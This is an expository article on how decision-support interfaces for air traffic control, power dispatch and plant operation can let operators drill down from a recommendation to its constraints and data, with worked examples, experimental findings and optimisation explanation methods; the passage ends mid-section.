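# Drill-down interfaces and the display of decision constraints in automated decision support for safety-critical work

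## What an operator needs to know about a recommendation

Automated decision support is software that recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. People use it in control rooms, cockpits, command posts and emergency departments, where a wrong action can be fatal and they may have only seconds to decide. A drill-down interface lets them open a recommendation and inspect the constraints and data behind it.

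In an example from air traffic control, two aircraft are converging at the same altitude in a sector, the block of airspace a controller is responsible for. Software recommends turning one of them 20 degrees to the left, and a window on the radar screen gives the controller 30 seconds to accept or reject the turn. If the controller does neither, the software sends the instruction itself. The turn would take the aircraft in front of the other, and the software predicts that the two will be 6 nautical miles apart at the closest point.

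The proposed turn is a recommendation, or advice, which is an action that software proposes and a person can accept or reject. The controller is the operator, the person who must respond to it. The software's objective is to keep the two aircraft apart while adding as little distance as possible. Its variables are the heading, speed and position of each aircraft, and it proposes to change only the heading of one aircraft. A constraint is a limit that an acceptable action must respect. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and the software in this example plans for 6 miles to keep one in reserve. The sector boundary is another constraint. The separation constraint is binding because the turn yields exactly 6 miles, meeting the software's limit with no margin. This is why the software proposes 20 degrees even though 15 would add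 less distance. The calculation uses ground radar, which measures where aircraft are, and ADS-B, a digital link over which aircraft broadcast their own position and speed.

Drill-down means moving on request from a recommendation to the constraints behind it, and then to the underlying data. In this case, the controller would open the turn, find the 6-mile limit and the aircraft that causes it, and then open that aircraft's latest position report. Transparency is a broader term that researchers use in two senses. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes it as the operator's awareness of what an automated system does and intends. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology,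 also cites a definition of it as an ability of the interface. The second sense is more useful for design because an interface may show something that the operator never takes in. Transparency here therefore means how far the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next.

### The limits, the calculation and the data

A controller who doubts a recommended turn may want to see the limits the environment imposes, the automation's calculation, or the data used for both. Designers have tended to treat the first two separately. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2025), a study of how people might supervise drone traffic near airports, uses "domain transparency" to mean a display of the boundaries within which any workable solution must lie. Engineering transparency covers how an algorithm explores and scores possible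 solutions. The paper adds operational transparency, which covers the system's status, goals and activities and their effects on the surroundings. It places domain transparency between the other two because the same boundaries confine both the solution and the search for it.

Limits and calculation differ because an algorithm works on a simplified picture of the world. The route-finding algorithm in Berning's thesis, for example, lays a square grid over the sector and divides time into fixed intervals. Starting from the aircraft's present cell, it marks the cells the aircraft could reach by the next interval without exceeding a maximum heading change, and it discards any leg that would bring the aircraft too close to an obstacle. It repeats this step once, so each route has a single intermediate turning point. It then works backwards from the destination and keeps only the routes that arrive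 within the permitted delay. Finally, it uses a cost function to score the remaining routes and selects either the shortest one or the one that stays furthest from obstacles.

The algorithm builds routes by joining the centres of grid cells, but an aircraft can turn at any point, so the algorithm never considers a safe and slightly shorter route between two centres. A controller may see that route and wonder why the software did not recommend it. A display of the physical limits alone would not show why; the controller would also have to see the grid. The choice of cost function has a similar effect, since switching from the shortest route to the widest margin can change the recommendation when nothing in the sky has changed. As Berning points out, smaller cells narrow the gap between the routes the algorithm considers and those an aircraft could fly, but the display of limits still does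 not show how the algorithm chooses among the remaining routes.

Errors in the data are harder to see, because they can corrupt the calculation and the picture of the limits together. Suppose that the broadcast position of the second aircraft lags 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position; field measurements have found offsets of that size between broadcast and radar positions. Suppose also that after the turn the two tracks cross at right angles and both aircraft fly at the same speed. Each aircraft then moves relative to the other along a line at 45 degrees to its track, and the lag shifts the predicted closest distance by

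7.5 × sin 45° ≈ 5.3 nautical miles.

The turning aircraft passes in front, where a lagging report makes the gap look wider than it is, so the true closest distance is about 0.7 miles instead of 6. A display of permitted headings, such as the solution space diagram used in air traffic research, would mark the turn as safe if it used the same broadcast position. The recommendation and the displayed constraint would agree, and both would be wrong. Only the radar position, which comes from an independent source, would contradict them.

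Extending the drill-down to the data, and showing where each item comes from, helps an operator respond when a source becomes unreliable. Bhaskara gives an example from a model of human-robot communication that Lyons published in 2013, in which a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to locate emergency zones. If an operator learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors, they can judge which of the robot's conclusions to distrust only if they know how it uses those readings.

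The software may also calculate correctly from sound data but apply a constraint that no longer matters. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work on people teamed with robots and planning software, describes an automated planner that considers three constraints. The operator has intelligence reports that the planner may lack, judges one constraint unimportant, and tells the planner to ignore it. An operator who could not see the constraints might never discover that an irrelevant one was making the plan worse.

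### Three levels of transparency

Several experiments in this field sort the content of their displays using a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. The model, usually called SAT, builds on Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft flying close together, infers something about their objective from the formation, and judges how likely an attack is. SAT divides what an interface should show about an agent in the same way. The sample lines below apply the model to the turn, with A as the turning aircraft and B as the other.

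| Level | What the interface shows | Sample display text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's aims, present state and proposed action | "Turn A left 20° to keep clear of B." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the constraints it considered | "A smaller turn would pass within 6 NM of B." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and the uncertainty | "Closest distance 6.0 NM in 4 min; position of B uncertain by 1 NM." |

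In the model, constraints belong to Level 2, so drilling down from advice to constraints takes the operator from Level 1 to Level 2. Operators do not have to go through the levels in order. The 2018 review treats them as independent kinds of information, and Bhaskara reports that the model's originators thought Levels 1 and 3 might suffice when time is short. The operator would then read the proposed action and its expected result, and decide.

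That shortcut is weak in the case of the lagging position report. The same calculation produces the proposed turn and the projected 6.0 miles, so the controller cannot use the projected distance to check the turn. The stated uncertainty of 1 mile does not help either, because it covers only the errors that the software can estimate. Level 2 would lead the controller to aircraft B, but the controller would still have to make the comparison with radar. The model has no separate level for where the data came from.

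Zou and Borst raise a different objection, that the SAT model does not explicitly cover how automation arrives at its decision. Operators may want to know this when the automation fails or behaves unexpectedly. In the example, "a smaller turn would pass within 6 NM of B" gives a reason for the turn but does not show whether the grid was too coarse to include a better one.

The numbering also makes the experiments look more uniform than they are. In Bhaskara's review, the lowest level usually carried only a proposal, such as "Change to convoy path recommended", and the next level added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. At higher levels, some studies added predicted outcomes, one added a statement of uncertainty, and one added when the agent had received its information. Two experiments on "high transparency" may therefore have tested different things, so comparing them requires checking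 what each one showed on the screen.

### Who has the authority to act

How much the operator must be able to check depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. It started from the premise that automation changes people's work as well as taking over part of it. Authority over a single recommendation can be arranged in at least three ways, each of which gives the operator a different job.

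When the software only gives advice, the operator carries out the action. If an air traffic controller ignores a recommended turn, the aircraft keep converging and the controller still has to find a solution. A view of all the permitted headings is then more useful than a detailed justification of one, since the controller may well choose another.

When the software needs approval, it can carry out the turn but waits for the controller's consent. If the controller doesn't respond, the conflict still goes unresolved. The controller only has to decide whether this particular turn is acceptable, but the display has to show how long it will remain acceptable, because a turn that gives 6 miles of separation now may give less a minute later.

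The opening case follows the third arrangement, action unless vetoed, which human-factors researchers call management by exception. The turn goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it within 30 seconds, so a controller who is busy with another aircraft accepts it without having read it. The controller must be able to find any reason to stop the turn within that time. A veto leaves the original conflict in place with less time to solve it, so the controller also needs to see the alternatives.

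Accepting a recommendation can leave the controller with less work than rejecting it, whether or not the advice is sound, and this can further bias the decision. Suppose the software does not steer the aircraft back to its route after the turn. If the controller accepts, they must later issue one instruction to return the aircraft to its route, whereas rejecting requires at least two instructions because they must first resolve the conflict manually.

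Some systems shift authority during the work. The 2018 review describes agents that take over in predefined circumstances, such as when the person is overloaded or too slow to react, and return control once the subtask is complete. The operator of such a system must also be able to see who holds authority at a given moment and what would cause it to shift.

According to the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the choice of what to automate should compensate for human vulnerabilities and exploit human strengths. People are poor at working out in their heads, within 30 seconds, how close two aircraft will come, but they may be good at noticing that an aircraft's reported position does not fit the radar picture, or at remembering something that never entered the computer. A veto is more valuable when the interface does the geometry and leaves the operator to make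 the comparisons that the software cannot.

### Misuse, disuse and the cost of checking

Here, misuse means accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice. The literature on automation also uses these words more broadly for relying on a system too much or too little, but the narrower senses fit the response to a single recommendation. The controller who lets the turn go ahead on the lagging position report commits misuse. If the report was accurate and the controller rejected the turn out of a general distrust of the software, that would be disuse, and it would lead to extra work and perhaps a worse turn.

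An operator can avoid disuse, the rejection of correct advice, by accepting every recommendation, and can avoid misuse, the acceptance of wrong advice, by rejecting every one. Experimenters therefore score responses to correct and wrong advice separately, using measures from signal detection. Both definitions also depend on some agreement about what "wrong" means. A turn that brings two aircraft within a mile of each other is plainly wrong, but a safe turn that adds three unnecessary miles is wrong only if economy was part of the objective. A controller who rejects the safe turn because of the added distance has hardly misjudged the software.

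Checking can prevent misuse, but it takes time and attention, and it can cause disuse when the operator misreads what the display shows. A rough condition sets these effects against one another. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the probability that a check exposes the error, and *L* the loss from acting on it. Let *f* be the probability that a check leads the operator to reject correct advice, *D* the loss from doing so, and *C* the cost of the time and attention spent. A check is worthwhile when

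*p · d · L* > (1 − *p*) · *f · D* + *C*.

With reliable software *p* is small, and most checks find no error. Checking can still be worthwhile where *L* is a collision. However, *C* is not small in a busy sector, because checking one turn takes the controller's attention away from the other aircraft. Interface design affects *d*, *f* and *C* because it can make an error easier to see, a sound recommendation harder to misread, and the inspection shorter.

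The interface can also determine when the operator has to deal with extra information. Under fixed transparency, the designer sets how much the interface shows, and every recommendation comes with the same amount to read or ignore. Under on-request transparency, the operator chooses case by case whether to open further information. Zou and Borst arrange their categories for a related idea, progressive disclosure, in which deeper information about an algorithm appears step by step. Berning supports this approach because too much information at once can overwhelm the operator and impair the use of the system. Drill-down is a form of on-request transparency. It spares the operator unneeded details, but it depends on the operator deciding to look. A controller who reads "6.0 NM" on the screen has little reason to open the position report that would show the figure is wrong.

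## Finding the constraints and variables that matter

An operator can see only the information that the designer has placed behind a recommendation. Design therefore starts with a list of the constraints and variables that could affect the decision. The software's code is not a sufficient source for this list because it contains only what the programmers chose to model. In the conflict between aircraft A and B, the software changes only headings, so a list taken from its code would omit the possibility that A could climb 1,000 feet instead.

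In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, the designer decides what to display by analysing the work domain, meaning the system the operator acts on and the laws and rules that govern it. The designer then displays the domain's constraints in a form people can take in quickly. The main purpose is to support operators when something happens that no procedure covers and they have to reason from how the system works.

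### Five levels linked by "why" and "how"

The analysis produces an abstraction hierarchy, a map of the work domain from its purposes down to its physical parts. Rasmussen proposed five levels for industrial processes, and aviation researchers have since adapted them. The table describes each level for aircraft conflict resolution and for the secondary cooling system of a nuclear power plant, which turns the reactor's heat into steam and electricity.

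| Level | Aircraft conflict resolution | Secondary cooling system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Safe and efficient flow through the sector | Electricity as demanded; safety |
| Abstract function | Laws of motion; separation | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | Manoeuvring; surveillance | Heat transfer; mass flow; feedback control; power supply |
| Physical function | Aircraft and sensors, and what each can do | Steam generation; condensation; flow control; turbine operation |
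| Physical form | Positions and speeds | Location, appearance and condition of components |

*Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* (Rasmussen and Goodstein, 1987) explains that, for any level, the level above shows why something is done and the level below shows how. The proposed turn belongs with manoeuvring, at the third level. The levels above show why A would turn: the motion of the two aircraft would otherwise bring them within 6 miles of each other, and the purpose is safe flow. The level below gives A's speed range and how steeply it can bank, and the lowest level gives the position and speed from which the turn would start. Drill-down mostly follows the "how" links, but a controller who doubts the whole plan also needs the "why" links.

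The links are many-to-many. A turn, a climb and a change of speed can each keep A clear of B, and the turn affects efficiency as well as safety because it adds distance. One position report from B is used to predict the distance between B and every aircraft near it. A designer can follow the "why" links upwards from B's transmitter to find all the recommendations that a fault there could make wrong.

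The hierarchy describes what is possible in the domain, regardless of whether a person or a machine does the work and what method they use. It therefore includes the climb, even though the software never evaluates that option.

Rasmussen and Goodstein also use the hierarchy to distinguish the causes of a malfunction, which spread upwards from the physical equipment, from the reasons for proper function, which come down from the purpose. They advise an operator facing a major disturbance to start at the top, deciding first whether the plant must go into a safer state and then whether other equipment can take over, before looking for the root cause. By the same reasoning, a controller who discovers that B's position report is wrong would secure the separation before investigating the transmitter.

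The cooling system shows why the upper levels belong on a display at all. Ham and Yoon, in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control* (2001), analysed a simplified simulation in which the water level in a steam generator changes at each time step according to a mass balance:

new level = old level + feedwater in + any leak from the reactor side − steam out.

The safe range for the level is 30 to 70, and 50 is normal. Suppose feedwater and steam both flow at 3 units per step with no leak, and then a valve fails and shuts off the feedwater. The level falls by 3 units per step and takes seven steps to drop below 30. A display of the level alone would show a safe value for the first six steps, while a display of the balance would show more going out than coming in from the first step. The feedwater also affects the steam generator's pressure, which is part of the energy balance,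 so an operator who corrects the level can upset the pressure.

Such a map is easier to build out of order than from top to bottom. In *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks*, Ham and Yoon (2000) start with the purposes and the variables that show whether the plant is meeting them. They then identify the basic functions, the equipment that performs them, and that equipment's variables and layout. After that, they work out the balances and priorities at the second level, draw the links, and divide the system into subsystems and components. The purposes must be those the system was built to serve, not an operator's aims during a shift. Designers may use more or fewer than five levels, provided the links still show "why" and "how".

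### From the hierarchy to a constraint table

A hierarchy lists functions and equipment, but a programmer also needs to know what to put on the screen. To work this out, the designer goes through the hierarchy level by level, asks what limits each entry, and records each limit in a table. Each row states whether the constraint is hard or a preference, where the information comes from, how often it changes, and whether the automation models it. The designer then adds limits that exist only in the software, such as the restriction to heading changes, because an analysis of the airspace cannot reveal them. The designer can find further constraints by asking experienced operators when they last had to overrule a plan, and why.

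For the turn, part of the table might look like this:

| Constraint | Hard or preference | Source | Update rate | Modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 NM or 1,000 ft between aircraft | Hard | Separation rules; radar and ADS-B positions | Rules rarely; positions every few seconds | Yes |
| 1 NM in reserve | Preference | Software setting | When someone changes it | Yes |
| A's speed range and turning ability | Hard | Aircraft performance data | With altitude and weight | Yes |
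| Least added distance | Preference | Flight plan | At each amendment | Yes |
| Heading changes only | Hard for the software, not for A | Design of the algorithm | At each software release | Yes |
| Thunderstorm to the left of A | Hard | Pilot's radio report | Irregular | No |
| Runway closed at A's destination | Hard | Telephone call from the airport | When it happens | No |
| Commander's intent to use the airspace north of A | Preference, unless it becomes an order | Military briefing | At each briefing | No |

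The division into hard constraints and preferences follows a NASA report on decision aids for pilots, *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools II* (Burian, Kochan and colleagues, 2017). In the report, a hard constraint concerns something that must happen, such as extending the flaps before take-off, because the aircraft may otherwise fail to gain lift and crash. A soft constraint concerns something desirable, often a matter of company policy, such as a routine radio call before the approach. The distinction matters in the table because software can treat both alike. The algorithm rejects any turn that passes within 6 miles, but a controller with no better option may legally use a turn that passes between 5 and 6 miles away. An interface that presents 6 miles as the limit would hide that option.

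The same report sorts the constraints on a flight into 11 categories, which a designer in aviation can use to check for gaps:

- time
- risk
- the pilot's workload and condition
- the state of the aircraft's systems
- phase of flight
- regulations and company procedures
- flight parameters such as altitude and speed
- installed equipment and its maintenance
- weather and other external conditions
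- critical events
- whether the cabin can support life

Some constraints have limits that nobody knows. During a fire in flight, for example, the crew have limited time to land, but nobody can tell them how much. The table should record this limit as "unknown", because an estimate shown as a plain number would look like a real limit. Other constraints leave a window of time, which a second condition can narrow. A crew can set the take-off flaps at any time between leaving the gate and starting the take-off run. But if there is slush on the taxiway, a decision aid might delay its reminder until the aircraft reaches the runway, so that slush does not freeze on the extended flaps. The row for the flaps therefore needs a reference to the row for the taxiway.

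A slow update rate can make a valid constraint misleading. Suppose the latest report on B is 12 seconds old and B flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. B has moved 1.6 miles since the report. If the tracks cross at right angles at equal speeds, as in the earlier example, the predicted closest distance is off by about 1.1 miles unless the software projects the position forward. This error is larger than the one-mile reserve. The table should give the update rate for the older of the two positions used in the prediction, because that position limits how current the predicted distance is.

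The rows marked "No" hold constraints that the operator may know about but that are missing from the automation. If the runway at A's destination has closed, A will have to divert, and the shortest way back to its old route is no longer useful. A constraint solver, a program that searches for actions satisfying a set of limits, can report which of its own constraints were binding, but the controller won't find the runway closure by drilling down into its calculation.

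How the designer handles such a row depends on its source. Weather radar could supply data on the thunderstorm directly. News of the closed runway arrives by telephone, so the software can use it only if the interface lets someone enter it quickly. A commander's intent is harder to enter because it may concern a later operation and rarely comes as a number, but the interface can at least show that the software has not taken it into account. Burian and colleagues point to a similar gap on the flight deck, where the status of some equipment may be recorded only in a handwritten logbook, although it affects what the pilots can safely do.

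### Experiments on finding faults

The case for this much analysis rests largely on process-control experiments in which participants looked for faults in simulated plants. The participants did not accept or reject recommendations, so the experiments are evidence about whether a fuller display helps people understand a system, but only indirect evidence about whether it helps them catch wrong advice.

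Ham and Yoon tested which levels of the hierarchy are useful apart from the graphics that usually accompany them, so they used plain bars, numbers and signs. In *The effects of presenting functionally abstracted information in fault diagnosis tasks* (2001), the first display showed only the physical state of the cooling system. A second added generalised functions, such as the flow through each valve, and a third added the balances of mass and energy instead. Both additions helped people diagnose faults, and the generalised functions helped more. Ham and Yoon prefer the explanation that participants could not easily connect the balances to the equipment two levels below without seeing the level in between.

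*Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control* reports their next two experiments, which tested this idea. All three displays now contained the generalised functions. The first contained nothing more, the second added the balances in a separate area, and the third placed each balance beside the flows that produce it. Twelve undergraduates, four for each display, diagnosed nine unfamiliar faults. Average diagnosis times were 220, 140 and 126 seconds, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Only the number of warning alarms differed significantly, at 39, 15 and 9.

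The second experiment was harder. Fifteen graduate students, five for each display, had to bring several variables into a target range within 480 seconds and hold them there. A fault appeared partway through, and they had to diagnose it while still running the plant. Ham and Yoon had also revised the grouped display to make its links more explicit. The results are averages per problem, and lower is better in every row.

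| Measure | Functions only | Balances added | Balances grouped with their flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 |
| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 |
| Alarms for exceeding a limit | 89 | 44 | 25 |
| Automatic recoveries from extremely unsafe states | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The displays made no significant difference before the fault, but after it all three differed significantly in how far the plant strayed from its targets. The two displays with balances held the same information, so the drop from 210 to 59 comes from the layout. Participants with the grouped display also diagnosed faults faster than either other group. With five students per display, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern held across all eight problems. The results also suggest that the amount of information alone does not explain performance.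 Ham and Yoon cite earlier work in which extra information made diagnosis worse because it did not fit the way people were reasoning.

Close grouping may slow fault detection, however. *Putting It All Together* (Burns, 2000) compares three ecological displays for a simulated conventional power plant of industrial size, all built from an abstraction hierarchy. One display placed items connected by "why" and "how" links close together in space but not in time, another in time but not in space, and the third in both. People detected faults fastest with the first, which Burns classes as low integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the third.

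A likely reason for the split is that detection requires noticing one abnormal value, which is easier when little surrounds it, while diagnosis requires comparing values across levels. When a recommendation appears, a controller has to notice if something about the turn looks wrong and then work out whether the cause lies in the separation limit, the calculation or B's position. One screen may not be the best way to support both tasks.

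Neither set of experiments shows how much ecological displays would help professional operators compared with the displays they already have. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, note that both sets used university students and that Burns did not compare ecological displays with conventional ones. They recruited six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant and tested them in a full simulator of that plant. Each crew used ecological displays, a computer version of the original wall panels, and an improved version of those panels with added graphics. A process expert scored the turbine operators against solutions experts had prepared beforehand.

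The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm of an event that the procedures did not cover. They showed no advantage in the other tasks, but with only six crews, the study could have missed a small one. The one clear benefit appeared where the method's theory predicts it, in situations that designers had not foreseen. There is less reason to expect a benefit for routine recommendations, whose limits operators know well.

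### When the sensors are wrong

A display that shows how all its variables relate to one another can look convincing even when the underlying data are false, so operators may keep trusting it after a sensor has failed. Vicente and Rasmussen discussed this danger in their 1992 paper, and it remains a common objection to ecological interfaces.

The cooling system suggests why the opposite can happen. Suppose the meters show 3 units of feedwater coming in and 3 units of steam going out, while a separate gauge shows the level falling by 1 unit per step. The readings cannot all be right unless water is escaping somewhere. Each looks normal on its own, but an operator who sees them side by side has reason to suspect a faulty meter or a leak. Without the separate gauge, the display would have to calculate the level from the two flows, and would show it as steady even if it was falling.

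The results of a process-control experiment on failure diagnosis fit this reasoning. The experiment compared an ecological interface with a conventional piping-and-instrumentation diagram, a schematic of the plant with its meter readings. It tested each display with a fully adequate set of sensors and with a minimal set. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological interface and the fully adequate set. With the minimal set, performance dropped much more for the ecological interface than for the diagram. It ended slightly lower with the ecological interface, but that final difference was not statistically significant.

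The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim, since ecological displays can help people find failures. In an air traffic experiment with lagging position reports, highlighted links between aircraft and constraints also helped participants identify the faulty aircraft in complex traffic. But the advantage depends on having enough independent measurements. The designer should therefore list every available source for each hard constraint in the constraint table and mark any constraint that has only one source.

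### What the method costs

The analysis grows quickly with the size of the system. Ham and Yoon's simulation has 11 monitored variables and 20 controls, which gives 220 pairs in which a control might affect a variable, and a real plant has far more. They expect the hierarchies of larger systems to have more layers and more tangled links. They also concede that designers may find the abstraction hierarchy hard to understand and apply, so they published a procedure for it. In aviation, Burian and colleagues found several layers of interacting constraints behind even the most basic task, keeping an aircraft on its intended path. A team with a limited budget can start with its software's recommendations and trace only the parts of the domain they affect, but it may then miss the alternatives an operator needs after rejecting a recommendation.

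Some of the required knowledge may be hard to recover. Manuals usually describe how equipment works, but according to Rasmussen and Goodstein, operators are seldom told the reasons for design choices. They need those reasons when they have to consider overriding an interlock, a device that blocks an action under set conditions. By then the engineer who knew the reason has often moved to another job, and someone has to search the minutes of old project meetings. Recording the reason for each constraint during design takes much less work.

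Operators also need time to train. In Ham and Yoon's two experiments on layout, students trained for about three hours before the first and four before the second, on a plant much simpler than a real one. They also had to show that they understood the plant's principles before they could take part. Earlier work they cite found that people needed theoretical knowledge of the process to get the most out of an ecological interface. For example, a display showing that inflow and outflow don't balance is of little use to an operator who doesn't know why they must.

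## Computing which constraints shaped the recommendation

A constraint table lists every limit that could affect a decision, but only a few of those limits shape any one recommendation. To explain a recommendation, the software has to identify those few, and the method depends on the type of algorithm. An optimiser searches for the plan that scores best among those that satisfy its constraints. It stores each constraint as an explicit formula, so a program can test how each one affected the result. A learned model, trained on past examples, usually contains no such formulas.

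### A dispatch problem worked by hand

Suppose a power control room must meet a demand of 100 MW over the next hour. Plant A produces electricity at 20 per MWh and has a capacity of 80 MW, but it sits behind a transmission line that can carry only 60 MW. Plant B, on the customers' side of the line, costs 50 per MWh and can produce 70 MW. With *a* and *b* as the two outputs in MW, the optimiser has to

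minimise 20*a* + 50*b*

subject to *a* + *b* = 100, *a* ≤ 60, *a* ≤ 80 and *b* ≤ 70, with neither output below zero. Plant A is cheaper, so the best plan uses all that the line can carry and takes the rest from B. The recommendation is A at 60 and B at 40, at a cost of 20 × 60 + 50 × 40 = 3,200 an hour.

Slack is the difference between a constraint's limit and what the plan uses, so a binding constraint has no slack. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable objective value changes when its limit moves by one unit.

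| Constraint | Limit (MW) | Plan uses (MW) | Slack (MW) | Saving per hour from one more MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from plant A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Capacity of plant A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Capacity of plant B | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

One more MW of line capacity would let A produce one more MW at 20 and B one fewer at 50, which would save 30 an hour. More capacity at either plant would save nothing, because neither plant is running at its limit. Demand also has a shadow price, which is 50 because B would have to supply the next MW. *Dual Analysis of Continuous-time Economic Dispatch and Its Price Implications* (2026) explains that electricity markets set local prices from these quantities. Here power is worth 50 on the customers' side of the line and 20 on A's side, and the gap of 30 is the line's shadow price.

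A shadow price holds only over a range. For a line limit *L* between 30 and 80 MW, the hourly cost is

20*L* + 50(100 − *L*) = 5,000 − 30*L*.

Above 80 MW, plant A's own capacity becomes the limit and the cost stays at 2,600. Below 30 MW, B would have to produce more than 70 MW and no plan works. A planner who multiplied the price of 30 by a 30 MW upgrade would expect to save 900 an hour, but the upgrade would save only 600 because A cannot produce enough to use the last 10 MW. The interface should therefore show the price alongside the range over which it holds.

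The binding constraint also depends on the objective. *YUKTI* (2026), a method for turning a described situation into a choice between plans, gives a case in which the budget binds when the aim is to reach as many people as possible. The same budget has slack under a compromise plan that holds up better if the assumptions are wrong. If the control room's policy were to keep 5 MW of the line free, A would run at 55 and the physical limit would have 5 MW of slack. The binding constraint would be the reserve, which someone chose, like the extra mile in the air traffic example.

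Modelling software often rewrites the constraints before the solver runs. A rule that an aircraft must stay within 20 degrees of its current heading becomes two rows, one for left turns and one for right. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a software library that records which rows came from which constraint, so a report can use the name the user wrote. Without such a record, a drill-down would show the operator a row number, such as "row 417", instead of that name.

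### Asking "why not?"

People who ask why they got one recommendation often have another in mind. A contrastive query, or "why not B?" question, names that alternative. To answer it, the program adds the alternative to the problem as a constraint, which is called forcing it, and solves the problem again.

If the operator asks "Why not A at 70?", the program adds the constraint *a* = 70. This conflicts with the line limit, so the solver finds no plan. "Infeasible" is a poor answer for an operator, so the program can then let the line exceed its limit and look for the smallest excess that makes the plan possible. This shows that A at 70 would overload the line by 10 MW. If the operator asks "Why not A at 50?", the plan breaks no limit, but B would have to supply 50 and the cost would rise by 300, to 3,500.

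Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, handle both cases with one test. They combine the original constraints, the user's alternative and a requirement that the cost be no higher than the optimum, then check whether any plan satisfies them all. If one does, the alternative is as good as the recommendation. If none does, they extract a conflicting set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one is dropped. For A at 70, the set contains the user's alternative and the line limit. For A at 50, it contains the user's alternative, the demand and the cost requirement, so the alternative is possible but worse.

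The worked example is a six-semester degree plan that starts in autumn. The software puts a programming course in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4. A compulsory course on operating systems runs only in autumn and requires one of two intermediate courses. Both intermediate courses run only in spring and require the programming course. Taking the programming course in semester 4 would delay the intermediate course to semester 6 and the compulsory course to semester 7, after the plan ends. The conflicting set contains eight rules besides the query. No single rule explains the recommendation, so a display that showed only the rule nearest to the question would leave the student puzzled.

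The conflicting set gives the reason but not the size of the effect. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the size. When a user asks why a plan includes neither a boiler nor a furnace, the system forces one of them into the plan, solves again and reports that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. Lera-Leri and colleagues deliberately omit such comparisons, citing research in which people found them unhelpful in explanations. That may suit a student choosing courses, but a dispatcher also needs the number, since a line may tolerate a 10 MW overload for a few minutes but fail under a 40 MW overload.

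A counterfactual query finds what would have to change for the alternative to become the recommendation. For A at 70, the smallest sufficient change is 10 MW more capacity on the line. The answer depends on which inputs the program may vary. If it may vary only demand, it will find no such change, because the line limits A to 60 regardless of demand.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) shows why such a query can be worth the extra calculation. In its five-node network, the cheapest generator, at 10 per MW, ran at only 233.8 of its 500 MW, while one costing 30 ran at 485.9. Four lines were full, and the one between nodes 4 and 5 had the highest shadow price, 53.2. The smallest change in demand that would bring the cheapest generator up to 400 MW was an extra 50 MW at a single node, which relieved the line between nodes 1 and 4. Power spreads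 over every available path in a network, so raising consumption in one place can free capacity in another. A list of constraints sorted by shadow price would therefore have put the wrong line at the top for this question. Nobody could order customers to use 50 MW more, though, so the result explains the dispatch but doesn't give the operator an action to take.

### When no plan works

Suppose a fault cuts the line's capacity to 20 MW. A can now deliver only 20 MW and B can produce at most 70 MW, so supply falls 10 MW short of demand. The smallest set of constraints that cannot all be met consists of the demand, the line limit and B's capacity.

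The deletion filter drops one constraint at a time to find a set that together makes a plan impossible. Without A's capacity limit of 80 MW, there is still no plan, so the procedure discards that limit. Without the line limit, A could produce 80 MW and a plan would exist, so the procedure keeps the line limit in the set. It keeps B's capacity limit and the demand for the same reason. The operator then sees the three constraints that together cause the problem and does not waste time on A's capacity.

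Larger problems can contain many conflicting sets of constraints of different sizes, and resolving one may leave another in place. Finding the smallest set takes a lot of computing, so commercial solvers use shortcuts that return some irreducible set, meaning one that no longer conflicts if any constraint is removed. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the solver they used finds the smallest set in most cases but does not guarantee it. An interface should not describe the set as the only explanation unless the program has checked that there are no others.

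Computing time also varies. For the degree plans, Lera-Leri and colleagues needed about a hundredth of a second to find most conflicting sets. For a standard collection of project-scheduling problems, the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem, and more than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. Several seconds are tolerable in planning, but a controller with 30 seconds to veto a turn may not get the answer in time unless the software computes answers to likely questions in advance.

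The operator still has to deal with the 10 MW shortfall. OptiChat can add an adjustable amount to each limit and minimise the total adjustment. In the dispatch example, overloading the line by 10 MW, running B 10 MW above its capacity and disconnecting 10 MW of customers all give the same total, so minimising it does not determine which to recommend. Chen and colleagues note that a designer can weight the adjustments differently to represent their costs, and the advice then depends on those weights.

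### Weights that hide a value judgement

Many optimisers use penalty weights from the start. The designer adds a penalty to the cost for every MW above a line's limit instead of forbidding the overload. The software can then return a plan even when none would keep every line within its limit, but it may also accept an overload because avoiding it would cost more than the penalty.

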